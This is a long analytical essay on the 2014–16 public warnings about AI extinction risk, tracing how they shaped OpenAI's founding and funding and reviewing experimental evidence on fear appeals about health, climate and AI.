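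Musk's own emails from 2016 are more about power. In February he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April he told an assistant that AI's power should not be "controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." Another email to Musk, listed in The Tech Emails Files, mentions his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship", and the writers shared it. (AGI was the founders' usual term for what they hoped to build.)

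The founders thus seem to have feared AI controlled by the wrong people at least as much as AI that nobody controlled. The fear that Google would control AI is a reason to open another laboratory, but Hawking had warned only that nobody might control it, which gives no obvious reason to open one.

Scott Alexander made a similar criticism within a week of the launch in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay that the Future of Life Institute also put on its website. He imagined a world that tries to prevent a monopoly on atomic weapons by mailing every household instructions for building them, and is soon destroyed. Altman had argued that "many, many AIs" would keep the occasional bad actor in check. Alexander replied that people were discussing who would "use" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave.

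On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is blacked out sent Musk Alexander's essay and warned that OpenAI's approach "may increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, partly agreed. He wrote that if AI improved very abruptly, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but should share everything for the time being, partly because doing so helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI did later become less open, which addressed Alexander's main objection but left Google with a more secretive competitor.

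Commercial interest explains the founding less well. OpenAI started as a non-profit and initially offered its founding team salaries of $175,000. Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, and Sutskever testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google. The founders expected some stock in Y Combinator's start-ups, and Altman had mentioned "startup-like compensation if it works", but people who mainly wanted money had better offers elsewhere. Altman told Musk that recruits were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

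Brockman testified that Musk was "very polarizing" to job candidates, attracting some and putting others off. He did not say whether Musk's warnings about AI were the reason.

### The billion-dollar pledge

Brockman's draft announcement gave a funding figure of $100 million. On 22 November 2015 Musk asked for a much bigger number, "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google's and Facebook's spending. He proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. The final announcement said that the funders had committed $1 billion and that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

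Most of the pledged money never came. OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. TechStory cites tax filings that show $133.2 million in donations up to 2021, about 13% of the pledge. Musk claimed in 2023 that he had given $100 million, but conceded at the trial that he had given $38 million.

| Money | Amount in $ million |
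| --- | --- |
| Musk's gift to FLI for safety research, 2015 | 10 |
| Estimated spending of the whole AI safety field, 2014–16 | 12 |
| Musk's gifts to OpenAI, up to 2020 | 38 |
| All donations to OpenAI's non-profit, up to 2021 | 133 |
| Pledge to OpenAI, December 2015 | 1,000 |
| Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, 2019–23 | 13,000 |

Musk spent nearly four times as much on OpenAI as on his gift to FLI. The other donors' giving is harder to compare with safety spending, because their donations cover more years than the safety estimates. But the gap was already there in 2016, when Musk's foundation gave $10 million that reached OpenAI through another charity, and the entire AI safety field spent about $6.6 million. The day after its launch, OpenAI had raised its founding team's salaries to $275,000. Six people on that salary would cost $1.65 million a year, as much as non-profits spent on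 all technical safety research in 2015.

OpenAI's computing soon cost more than its staff. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train neural networks. He estimated that the hardware would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run for a year. The total of up to $18 million was nearly three times what the whole AI safety field had spent in 2016.

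Some of this money paid OpenAI's safety researchers rather than funding the building of AI, and the estimates of safety spending also include those researchers. Not every donor gave out of fear, either. Amazon Web Services and Infosys, two of the original backers, sell computing services and had business reasons to be involved.

Microsoft's $13 billion is much larger than anything else in the table, and fear of extinction does not explain it. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that the company wanted insight into AI because Google's advances were leaving it behind. The warnings could have contributed to this investment only indirectly, by helping to create OpenAI.

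### Whether OpenAI made AI arrive sooner

In its first two years, OpenAI was too small to have changed the pace of AI very much. It had 55 staff in the summer of 2017. OpenAI estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's had 15,000 to 20,000, compared with its own 600. Several of its researchers had come from laboratories that would gladly have kept them, so at first it mostly moved talent from one laboratory to another.

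However, the founders were in a hurry from the start. Two months after the launch, Musk wanted "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed in order to be in the business of building *safe* AGI: the best AI results every year, more GPUs, more staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage", but not safety research.

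A charity could not afford such an advantage. OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to Altman's testimony in techyes.pages.dev's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Moskovitz's foundation was one of its large donors, so the fortune behind Open Philanthropy also helped to fund an AI developer. The founders had been discussing a for-profit company since 2017. OpenAI has published notes of a call that September in which Musk says they must "not lose moral high ground" in making the change. He wanted control, the others refused, and he left in February 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft then invested.

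Two witnesses recalled an argument about racing to build AGI at Musk's farewell meeting with the staff. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, said Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he was worried that somebody else would misuse it. Achiam told him this was reckless, and Musk called him a "jackass". Brockman recalled Musk saying that catching up mattered most and that he would not work on safety, since there was no purpose in sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not. Both witnesses had large stakes in OpenAI and reason to make Musk look bad, but their accounts agree, and Musk's earlier emails about DeepMind make them easy to believe. If they are accurate, Musk was by then using fear of AI as an argument for putting safety second.

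OpenAI probably had its strongest effect on the pace of AI later, through ChatGPT and the competitors its people founded. Seven former OpenAI leaders started Anthropic, and Musk launched xAI in 2023. The judge said, with the jury out of the room, that "despite these risks" Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space".

Google might have produced much the same technology without OpenAI. It had the money and the computers, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. Sutskever himself believed that faster hardware had driven the previous five years of progress and that the right algorithms would follow. If so, OpenAI had more effect on who was ahead, and perhaps on how soon companies released their systems, than on what anyone could eventually build. The trial documents don't show how many months or years OpenAI saved, if any.

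Stuart Russell, the only technical expert Musk's side called, thought the competition was dangerous. He told the court that there was a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", as eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* reports, and that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage. He also testified, according to PC Gamer, that AI leaders, including at Google DeepMind, felt they were in a race they could not leave. Musk's lawyers were paying him $5,000 an hour, but he had been saying similar things for years. His testimony is about the danger of a race among several companies and doesn't establish whether there would have been one without OpenAI.

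### Safety researchers on the payroll

OpenAI's defenders can point to the people it has employed. Zico Kolter, a safety researcher who sits on its board, testified that about 200 people there work on safety. In 2016, all companies combined had about five. Kolter also testified that he had not seen the company put profit first. OpenAI staff helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. If Google was going to build advanced AI anyway, a rival that employed such people may have been an improvement.

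The figure of 200 should be discounted somewhat because the teams Kolter described include some that maintain guardrails on OpenAI's products and investigate misuse of those products. OpenAI would not need that work if it had no products, and much of it is not research on very capable future systems.

Fear also influenced how the founders set the company up. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws requiring board approval for the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. A purely commercial start-up would hardly have thought of this. But the board's power proved weak in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman, whom some of them considered dishonest, and he returned within days with a new board.

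After the argument with Musk, Achiam received a golden jackass trophy from Dario Amodei, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." Some of the safety-minded staff, including Amodei, eventually left. Amodei's company, Anthropic, also employs safety researchers and competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models. Musk agreed under cross-examination that for-profit AI companies, including his own company, xAI, create a safety risk.

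## Experiments on frightening messages about health and climate

OpenAI's founders believed that AI might be catastrophic and started a laboratory in response. When Monmouth's interviewers raised the same possibility in 2015, most Americans said they were not worried. Psychologists have spent about 70 years studying why a frightening message moves some people to act, makes others defensive and has no effect on the rest. Their experiments have an advantage over polls, funding records and emails because they choose at random who gets the frightening version, so they can tell what it caused. But most of these experiments are about things like smoking, condoms and tetanus jabs, which have little in common with AI.

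### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat to them. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed an influential account of why fear appeals sometimes fail in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, and developed it in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995). Witte's "extended parallel process model" has four steps:

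1. People judge the threat: how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems real, they become afraid and judge the recommended response. They ask whether it would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message recommends nothing, they rely on what they already believe.
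3. If efficacy outweighs the threat, they try to control the danger by changing their attitudes, plans or behaviour.
4. If the threat outweighs efficacy, they try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, play down the danger, or resent whoever is frightening them.

On this model, people who are moderately confident that they can avert a threat will go along with a message as the threat grows, until the danger seems hopeless and they give up. A speaker who moves from lost jobs to human extinction without offering a bigger remedy would therefore risk losing listeners who had been persuaded.

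Witte also devised a score to predict whether people will act on a warning (a positive score) or respond defensively (a negative one). Each person gives two ratings from 1 to 7 for each of four factors. Severity and susceptibility ratings add up to the threat total, and response efficacy and self-efficacy ratings add up to the efficacy total. The score is the efficacy total minus the threat total. In one of Witte's examples, a person with a threat total of 22 and an efficacy total of 7 scores −15. If the efficacy total rises to 23, the score becomes +1.

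The table applies this rule to three people who heard in 2014 that AI might end humanity. All the ratings are invented.

| Invented ratings | Member of the public | Wealthy donor | AI researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | 7, 6 | 7, 6 | 5, 4 |
| Susceptibility | 4, 3 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Threat total | 20 | 21 | 11 |
| Response efficacy | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Self-efficacy | 1, 1 | 7, 6 | 6, 6 |
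| Efficacy total | 6 | 23 | 16 |
| Efficacy minus threat | −14 | +2 | +5 |

The member of the public takes the danger seriously but can't think of anything to do about it. Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race, but he didn't suggest anything viewers could do. According to the model, this person will change the subject, joke about the Terminator or accuse Hawking of scaremongering. The donor finds the threat slightly greater but expects research to help and can pay for it, as Musk did in January 2015.

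The score is misleading for the AI researcher, who agrees with Andrew Ng that dangerous AI is very far off. At +5, the researcher appears the most likely of the three to act, but in Witte's own model, someone who sees almost no chance of harm never gets past the first step. The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) describes a possible fix, which is to multiply the ratings so that motivation is zero if any rating is zero.

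Witte's example of this problem is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988, American officials said 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but few people used it because they assumed their own homes were safe. Telling Ng's sympathisers that safety research was easy might have failed for the same reason. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* avoided this problem by describing accidents with ordinary machine-learning systems, which made the harm seem nearer and the work more feasible.

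Witte tested the score in two pilot studies, with 40 and 146 students who had read a message about AIDS, and found only weak support for it. In both, students with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms but not reliably stronger intentions to use them. Six weeks after the second study, they did not report significantly more condom use either. Witte also standardised the ratings before subtracting them, so a score only shows where someone stands relative to the rest of the sample, and about half of any group will come out positive. The −14 in the table therefore illustrates the reasoning and is not a forecast.

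The model is also hard to apply to AI because someone who fears superintelligence can't do much alone, unlike a smoker, who can quit. Witte counts angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear. But when only companies and governments can reduce a danger, protest may be one of the few ways an ordinary person can act on it.

### How well fear persuades

On average, frightening messages persuade people slightly. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined the results of more than 100 articles. An abridged French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), gives correlations between the strength of a fear appeal and its effects of 0.14 for attitudes, 0.11 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour. The correlation with defensive reactions was higher, at 0.20.

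The same warning can therefore win over some people in an audience and alienate others, which an average doesn't show. For AI safety, it matters a great deal who reacts which way. If Musk's remarks won over one donor with $10 million and annoyed a hundred computer scientists, they would look like a failure in a survey of all 101 people.

The largest of these reviews, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. It compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the two groups differed by 0.29 standard deviations (*d* = 0.29), so the typical person who saw the more frightening message ended up closer to its position than about 61% of the comparison group. Witte and Allen's correlations indicate an effect of nearly the same size, since a correlation of 0.14 corresponds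 to a *d* of about 0.28.

In 21 samples, experimenters compared a very frightening message with a moderately frightening one and found practically no difference in persuasiveness (*d* = −0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). If this holds for AI, Musk's 2014 warning about a demon persuaded people no better than a more moderate warning would have, although it may have reached more of them.

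Messages that stressed how severe a threat was, and not how likely it was to affect the audience, changed attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behaviour. Hawking's and Musk's warnings were largely of this kind. They described an enormous harm without saying when, how or whether it would reach people.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also report that messages mentioning death worked as well as those that didn't, but their figures are less clear. Among samples measured on the same day, the effect was 0.16 with the word "death" and 0.34 without it. The team treated results with overlapping confidence intervals as equal, which is a very strict test for a difference. The gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which is significant by a conventional test. But it is one of many comparisons and didn't persist in the samples measured later, so it is at most a hint that talk of extinction weakens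 a message.

A message can also frighten people without persuading them. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found that threatening road-safety messages strongly increased fear, with a correlation of 0.64. But in Tannenbaum's review, the 27 samples on driving safety showed an average persuasive effect of only 0.11, and the true effect could easily be zero. Polls showing more fear of AI are therefore not evidence that people will support anything in particular.

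### Whether fear backfires when people feel helpless

The two main reviews disagree about whether a frightening message that people have no way to act on is merely less persuasive or makes them reject it. This matters for the warnings of 2014 if the public had no way to act on them.

| Review | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments that measured behaviour | Threat had an effect only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31); efficacy had an effect only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71) |
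| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples that measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour | Fear worked with a statement about efficacy (*d* = 0.43) and without one (*d* = 0.21) |

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, concluded that campaigners should use threats only when pilot studies show that their campaign raises efficacy. Tannenbaum's team concluded that nobody has identified any circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

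Much of the disagreement comes from which studies each team accepted. Peters and his co-authors accepted only experiments that measured what people actually did and that varied threat and efficacy independently, so that some people got both, some got one and some got neither. This is the right design for the question, but only six studies qualified. Tannenbaum's team accepted far more studies, most of which did not vary efficacy. To study its role, the team compared experiments whose messages included a statement about efficacy with experiments whose messages did not. Those experiments also differed in topic, audience and much else.

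The two teams also meant different things by a lack of efficacy. People who read a lung cancer leaflet that doesn't mention quitting smoking still have efficacy, because they already know that quitting is possible and that it helps. Most people who heard the 2014 warnings had no prior idea of what could be done about superintelligence, so Peters's low-efficacy groups represent them better than the audiences for Tannenbaum's messages without an efficacy statement.

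Tannenbaum's own list of results gives Peters some support. In all nine listed studies that labelled their groups as having low or high efficacy, the frightening message worked better in the high-efficacy groups. In six of them, its effect in the low-efficacy group was below zero, though in two of those six it was practically zero. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, the effect was −0.01 among 277 people with low efficacy and 0.81 among 278 with high efficacy. In a study of bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, the effects were −0.60 and 1.40, but each group had only 22 people. Two other studies compared including a message about efficacy with leaving it out, and found slightly larger effects without it.

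So frightening people without convincing them that they can do something effective about the threat probably does little, and may sometimes do harm, but the samples are too small to show that it backfires. Witte and Allen found no significant interaction between threat and efficacy. In their analysis, frightening messages with low efficacy still persuaded people better than mild ones, but they also produced the most defensive responses.

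The dispute over whether fear appeals work continues. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, a later article by Kok, Peters and others revived it and drew at least seven published comments. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while a group that campaigns against drug abuse thinks they don't work. There is more agreement that fear appeals should include information about coping with the danger. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a sceptical review, concludes that this information matters more than information about the danger itself, and Tannenbaum's team also recommends including it.

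In the experiments behind Peters's figures, information about efficacy had no effect on people who did not feel threatened. FLI's open letter of January 2015 consisted almost entirely of such information. If the finding applies to AI safety, a donor who had never heard that AI might be dangerous would have had little reason to care about the letter. Musk's warnings and the letter may therefore have worked better together than either would have separately.

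### How far the health experiments apply

Most of this research measures what one person thinks or does shortly after one message. In 194 of the 244 samples for which Tannenbaum's team recorded the timing, experimenters measured the effect the same day. More than half the samples consisted of university students, and the average age was under 23. Two-thirds of participants were women, and fear appeals worked better in samples with more women. If that trend held for an audience that is 90% male, the average effect would fall from 0.29 to about 0.12, though extrapolating that far gives only a rough estimate.

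In health experiments, the threat is usually to the participants themselves. An exception in Tannenbaum's list is a 1965 study by Powell, which compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. The effects were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 respectively. These numbers are very unreliable because each group had fewer than 30 people, but people may still react differently when the threat is to a whole country, let alone humanity.

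The experiments also do not measure how a message affects the reputation of the people behind it. An anti-smoking leaflet that irritates its readers does not discredit cancer research, which was already well respected. But many people were hearing of AI safety for the first time in 2014, and a famous person's warning may have been all they knew about it.

### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does, because its harm is collective and largely in the future, and no individual can prevent it. In 2011 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published two experiments in which dire messages about global warming made some people doubt it more. They attributed this to just-world beliefs, the conviction that people generally get what they deserve. Someone who believes this will find it hard to accept that innocent children will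 suffer for what earlier generations did, and may reject the evidence instead.

In their first experiment, 97 Berkeley students read an article that opened with the same facts about global warming but ended with apocalyptic consequences for half of them and possible solutions for the rest. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about warming after the apocalyptic ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences suggesting either that the world was just or that it wasn't, then watched videos of children in danger. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their carbon emissions.

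The just-world explanation is plausible, but the first experiment also fits Witte's model, because only the hopeful ending offered solutions. The second experiment isolates just-world beliefs better, but it had only 45 participants, and all of them saw the frightening videos, so it doesn't show what a calmer message would have done.

Later work has not shown that gloomy messages generally backfire, though a backlash like the one Feinberg and Willer found may happen with some audiences and messages. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions made people less distressed but also less motivated to act. In 2020 Brandi Morris and colleagues reported three experiments in which climate stories with pessimistic endings increased people's sense of risk. In two of these, the pessimistic endings also strengthened people's belief that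 their own actions matter, the opposite of what we would expect if gloom made them feel helpless.

Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole studied images instead of arguments in *Fear Won't Do It* (2009), using interviews, group discussions and sorting exercises with British participants. Dramatic pictures of disaster made climate change seem important, but also made people feel unable to do anything about it. Pictures of household measures, such as energy-saving light bulbs, made people feel more capable but did less to convince them that the problem was important. The study was small and did not measure behaviour, but it suggests why the Terminator pictures that newspapers printed beside stories about AI could attract readers to the subject without getting them involved.

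Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team published by far the largest experiment in 2024. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to a control group or one of 11 short interventions, including a gloomy text about the consequences of climate change intended to arouse negative emotions. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task of picking out numbers on a screen. The team planted trees in return for completed pages.

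The gloomy text raised information sharing by 12.1%, the most of the 11 interventions. Making climate change feel closer raised belief in it the most (2.3%), and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most (2.6%). None of the interventions increased the effort people made to get trees planted, and several reduced it, including the gloomy text. Part of this reduction might be due to tiredness or impatience, since participants had already worked through an intervention when they reached a dull task.

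This is the climate result most relevant to the warnings of 2014, because it measured sharing and effort separately, and people often conflate the two. The same message spread further, but its audience did less work. Musk's "nukes" tweet also spread widely, but AI safety mainly needed people to do years of difficult research. However, the number of trees planted by a random sample is a poor guide to a field that needed a few dozen researchers and a handful of donors. Vlasceanu's team measured the average response, which an unusually strong reaction from one reader in ten thousand would hardly have changed.

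### Crying wolf

Warnings can also damage credibility later if the danger does not arrive. In laboratory experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told people to expect a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they showed less fear.

False alarms may lead to deaths outside the laboratory. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that more people died where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that Simmons and Sutter did not account for, but this result would be expected if people learn to ignore warnings.

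Other studies have found weaker effects of false alarms. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha and then Hurricane Fran led to evacuation orders within two months. The false alarm over Bertha played little part in people's decisions about Fran. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants used forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions, but none of the famous AI warnings of 2014 included a probability.

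It is unclear whether those warnings count as false alarms. Hawking gave no date and Gates gave a distant one, but in November 2014 Musk posted a comment on Edge.org, soon removed, that put the risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. The ten years ended without a catastrophe, so anyone who remembers the comment could fairly hold it against him. But the public does not seem to have become harder to alarm, since Monmouth found more worry about AI threatening human existence in 2023 than in 2015. Tornado warnings are also easier to learn from than AI warnings, because residents find out within an hour whether each one was right.

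### Scientists who take a side

Many scientists fear that they will lose credibility if they campaign. In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether they do with 1,235 Americans, who each read a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. In one version, the scientist only reported a finding. In others, he described the risks, urged people to act on climate change, or called for a particular policy. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations, and not when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants. This suggests that people object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself.

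By this standard, Musk's call for some regulatory oversight was unlikely to do much harm to his credibility. But the fictional scientist was speaking about his own subject, whereas Hawking and Musk were not AI researchers. The participants also read only one post, and years of campaigning may do more damage to a reputation. A survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, published by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues in 2025, found that about half wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, and far fewer opposed it.

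Taking sides in party politics can do more damage. Floyd Zhang showed some Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Donald Trump's supporters who saw this trusted *Nature* much less as a source of information about COVID-19. They also trusted American scientists in general slightly less, even though the endorsement came only from *Nature*'s editors. This is the best evidence that one prominent voice can damage the standing of a whole profession. The 2014 warnings were not tied to either American party, so they were less likely to cause this harm than similar warnings would be now, when worry about AI divides liberals from conservatives.

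Audiences also notice whether speakers follow their own advice. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found in 2016 that people thought climate researchers who used a lot of energy themselves were less credible, and were less inclined to follow their advice on saving it. Musk's critics could make a similar complaint after he helped found OpenAI.

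## Experiments on warnings about AI

Researchers have also tested warnings about AI directly, without relying on analogies to smoking or the climate. One experiment dates from 2016, but most came after ChatGPT's release, so nearly all the participants knew what a capable chatbot could do, unlike the people who heard Hawking on the BBC in 2014, who had never used one.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

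Etzioni and Ng complained in the 2010s that talk of superintelligence distracted people from nearer problems such as job losses. Many more critics made the same complaint in 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was back in the news. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in which *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

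The reasoning is that people and institutions have limited attention and copy one another in deciding what deserves it, so a vivid danger draws attention away from a duller one. But a story about extinction might instead draw attention away from something unrelated to AI, or make readers more suspicious of AI in general.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat, five about its present harms, five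 about its benefits, or none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

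| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophic headlines | Adjusted *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability of causing them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
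| Impact if they happen | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The other change, a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, just misses the usual threshold for significance. It would have been decent evidence of distraction if it had recurred, but it didn't in the third experiment, which had more participants. Even people who had just read about catastrophe thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

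This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals care less about bias or jobs. However, participants could rate every danger as high as they liked, whereas a newspaper editor or a parliamentary committee often has to choose between them. Participants also answered straight after reading. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

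The evidence on institutions is only observational. In late 2023, the researcher Grunewald looked for signs that the wave of publicity about extinction that spring had set back people working on AI's present harms. They were still receiving funding. The Ford Foundation had granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and in August 2023 it granted $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Prominent critics of the extinction warnings gained Twitter followers faster than before. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

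The best evidence on the other side was Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

Grunewald also used Google search data to estimate whether interest in existential risk reduced interest in other AI topics. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches about the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The calculation assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affected both sets of searches, which Grunewald admits is unlikely. Grunewald also discloses working in AI governance, closer to the people who worry about extinction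 than to their critics.

Interest in AI of every kind was growing in 2023, so work on present harms could have gained money and followers, but fewer than it would have without the publicity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines the distraction argument premise by premise and finds its claims "largely unsupported". But it relies partly on Grunewald, so the two sources are not fully independent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the matter as contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and notes that the Zurich experiments leave open questions about funding and regulation.

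The 2014 warnings hardly distracted officials at all, to judge by the White House report of 2016, which put present risks first.

### What an alarming text does to its readers

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes the experiment closest in time to the 2014 and 2015 warnings. In autumn 2016, Scott Alexander asked about 3,000 people to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous, including part of the Wait But Why series and a draft by Alexander. The fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo. Alexander removed the writers' names, and about nine in ten participants did not know, or could only vaguely guess, whose essay they had read.

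Readers' concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The four AI essays did not differ significantly in their effects, but together they raised concern more than the placebo did. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. This is one of the few tests with any follow-up, though roughly a third of the participants did not return for it.

The half-point increase is modest for a long essay, but the respondents read a blog that had discussed AI risk for years. About 60% already knew the debate fairly well and only 2% had never heard of it, so many had little left to learn. They also liked Alexander, and one commenter suspected that some had raised their scores to be agreeable.

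Johanna Roniger, a master's student at Oxford, compared warnings in different tones in a later experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group read nothing. The others each read an article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe because someone misused it or it got out of control. One version covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. Lightspeed Grants, a funding programme, supported the study.

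The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the frightening article rated the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. The frightening article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in developing some AI systems.

The frightening article had no such advantage for ordinary regulation. Roniger asked about a federal agency that would oversee AI much as the government regulates medicines. All three articles increased support for it, with no significant differences between them. In Roniger's analysis, people who felt more fear were more supportive, but so were people who thought regulation would work and people who found the article credible. The frightening article was the least credible of the three, which may explain why support was slightly higher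 after the hopeful one. The finding about belief in regulation resembles Witte's model, in which fear leads to action only if people believe in the remedy.

Roniger randomised the articles, not the feelings or beliefs they produced, so the explanation is less secure than the differences in perceived risk. She also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may have mattered. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, her results count against the view that alarm is needed to win support for regulation, because a calmer article that explained the danger won at least as much support.

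In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that their method could detect a change at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks. The packet compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, as Musk had in 2014.

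After the reading, the 97 people in the analysis had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. If the second result is right, alarming people about AI can also make them doubt one of the main remedies. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so some of the drop could come from the questions. The result about society is much firmer because they asked that question in the same words both times. The data were inconclusive on whether the reading changed people's views about humans losing control of AI, the subject closest to Hawking's warning.

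### Hawking on video and Soares at Harvard

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of existential threats, tested one of the 2014 warnings. Alexia Georgiadis showed news items to 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, in ten surveys of 50. The items included a 2023 video entitled "Elon Musk LAST WARNING" and a CNN video of Hawking saying that AI could end the human race. Before and after watching or reading one item, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century.

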